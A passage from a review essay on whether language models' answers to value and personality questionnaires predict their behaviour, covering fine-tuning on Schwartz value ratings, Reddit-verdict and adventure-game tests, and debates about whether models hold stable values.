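Within each model, higher self-report scores go with higher behaviour scores. But model B has the higher average self-report score and the lower average behaviour score. A hospital choosing between two models needs to compare scores across models, while a developer checking what a new system prompt changed needs to compare scores within one model.

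How the researchers administered the questionnaires explains more of the disagreement. Contreras always used fresh conversations, and most of the models in the other study also no longer showed a correlation when tested that way. His items asked about general tendencies rather than intentions for one known task.

The tasks matter too, since honesty and sycophancy gave very different results within the same study. They can't be the whole explanation, because nobody has tested Contreras's items on Kocielnik's tasks or vice versa. Contreras's design is closer to that of value surveys, because the PVQ also uses general questions and researchers mostly use it to compare respondents.

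### Training a model on survey answers

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing a model's value ratings also changes its judgements. The researchers wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and turned them into 16,000 survey questions. For each value, they trained a copy of the model to rate that value 1 out of 6 while keeping its original ratings for the other nine. They trained a control copy the same way but left all its ratings unchanged. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B, which are small and no longer recent.

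On statements left out of training, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The main test of behaviour used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o labelled the main value in each post and the verdicts that someone who cares a lot about that value and someone who cares little about it would give. In one example, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend money. Someone who values security would side with the poster, and someone who cares little about it would side with the friend. Two people checked 290 of these labels and found them mostly reasonable.

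Nie and colleagues measured how much probability moved towards the low-commitment verdict:

gain = change in *P*(low) − change in *P*(high) + ½ × change in *P*(remaining verdict)

If training moves 10 percentage points from the high-commitment verdict to the low-commitment one, the gain is 20 points. The average gain was 5.1 points for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama and 18.5 for Qwen3. Qwen3's gain, the largest, is equivalent to moving about 9 percentage points directly from high to low commitment. Lowering self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence or universalism had the intended effect in all three models. Lowering power clearly worked only in Llama, and lowering conformity did not clearly work in any of them.

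The wording of the training statements strongly affected the gains. Many statements about conformity described restraint, such as following an organisation's procedures. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the gain for conformity became positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements to describe restraint changed Qwen3's gain from +14.6 to −11.8, although they were still meant to express universalism. Training on a survey item may therefore teach something narrower than, or different from, the value its author intended.

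A second test used text-based adventure games. Models trained to rate achievement low scored fewer points, but training models to rate power low had no consistent effect on how much power they sought. The statements about power were about things like legitimate authority and recognition, whereas the games counted harmful ways of gaining power.

This experiment is the best evidence that ratings and judgements have a common source in the model, since changing one changed the other. But the ratings of a model without this training may not predict its judgements, because training on 16,000 answers may create a link that was weak or absent before. A useful control would be to train a model to give low ratings to statements unrelated to values, since that might also change its judgements.

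### Poor questionnaires, poor tests or no stable values

The first possible explanation for the weak links is that the questionnaires are too general. Specific questions did better than the Big Five, and STONIC's ratings of concrete responses also did well, which supports this explanation. But writing questions about models' own habits did not help Contreras, and the models' rankings on his direct and scenario items were unrelated (−.07), even though both sets of items covered the same tendencies. Better wording alone is therefore unlikely to make ratings match behavior. A very specific question also loses much of a value survey's appeal, because someone who can describe the exact decision in advance could simply test the model on it.

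Weak behavioural tests may also explain gaps between stated and revealed preferences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Gu and others that found large differences between the two. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that the models in that work never faced the consequences of their choices. It had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and found that they all had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks.

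Such similarity can hide a real link between ratings and behavior. *Knowing But Not Doing* also reports nearly identical patterns of choice across its ten models (a correlation of about 1.0), which leaves almost no differences for their ratings to predict. But similarity can't explain Contreras's result on guardedness, because people saw clear and repeatable differences between those models.

The most radical explanation is that models have no stable values for a questionnaire to measure. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing a model's deployment context shifted its preferences and values far more than paraphrasing, reordering options or changing the temperature did. It describes a model's preferences as a family of stances tied to contexts. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?*, a model asked the same value question repeatedly gives a distribution of answers rather than one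 fixed answer.

Neither finding means there is nothing to measure, because a distribution can have a stable average, and people also behave differently at work and at home. The strong version of this explanation also conflicts with STONIC, where ratings predicted choices in all four collections. A weaker version, in which a model has fairly stable tendencies within a role but not across roles, fits the evidence better.

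Researchers can tell the explanations apart by repeating both the questionnaire and the behavioural test in the context where they expect to use the model. If the ratings are consistent across repeats but the behaviour isn't, as with sycophancy, rewriting the questionnaire won't help. If both are consistent but still don't correlate, as with guardedness, the questionnaire measures how the model describes itself but not how it behaves.
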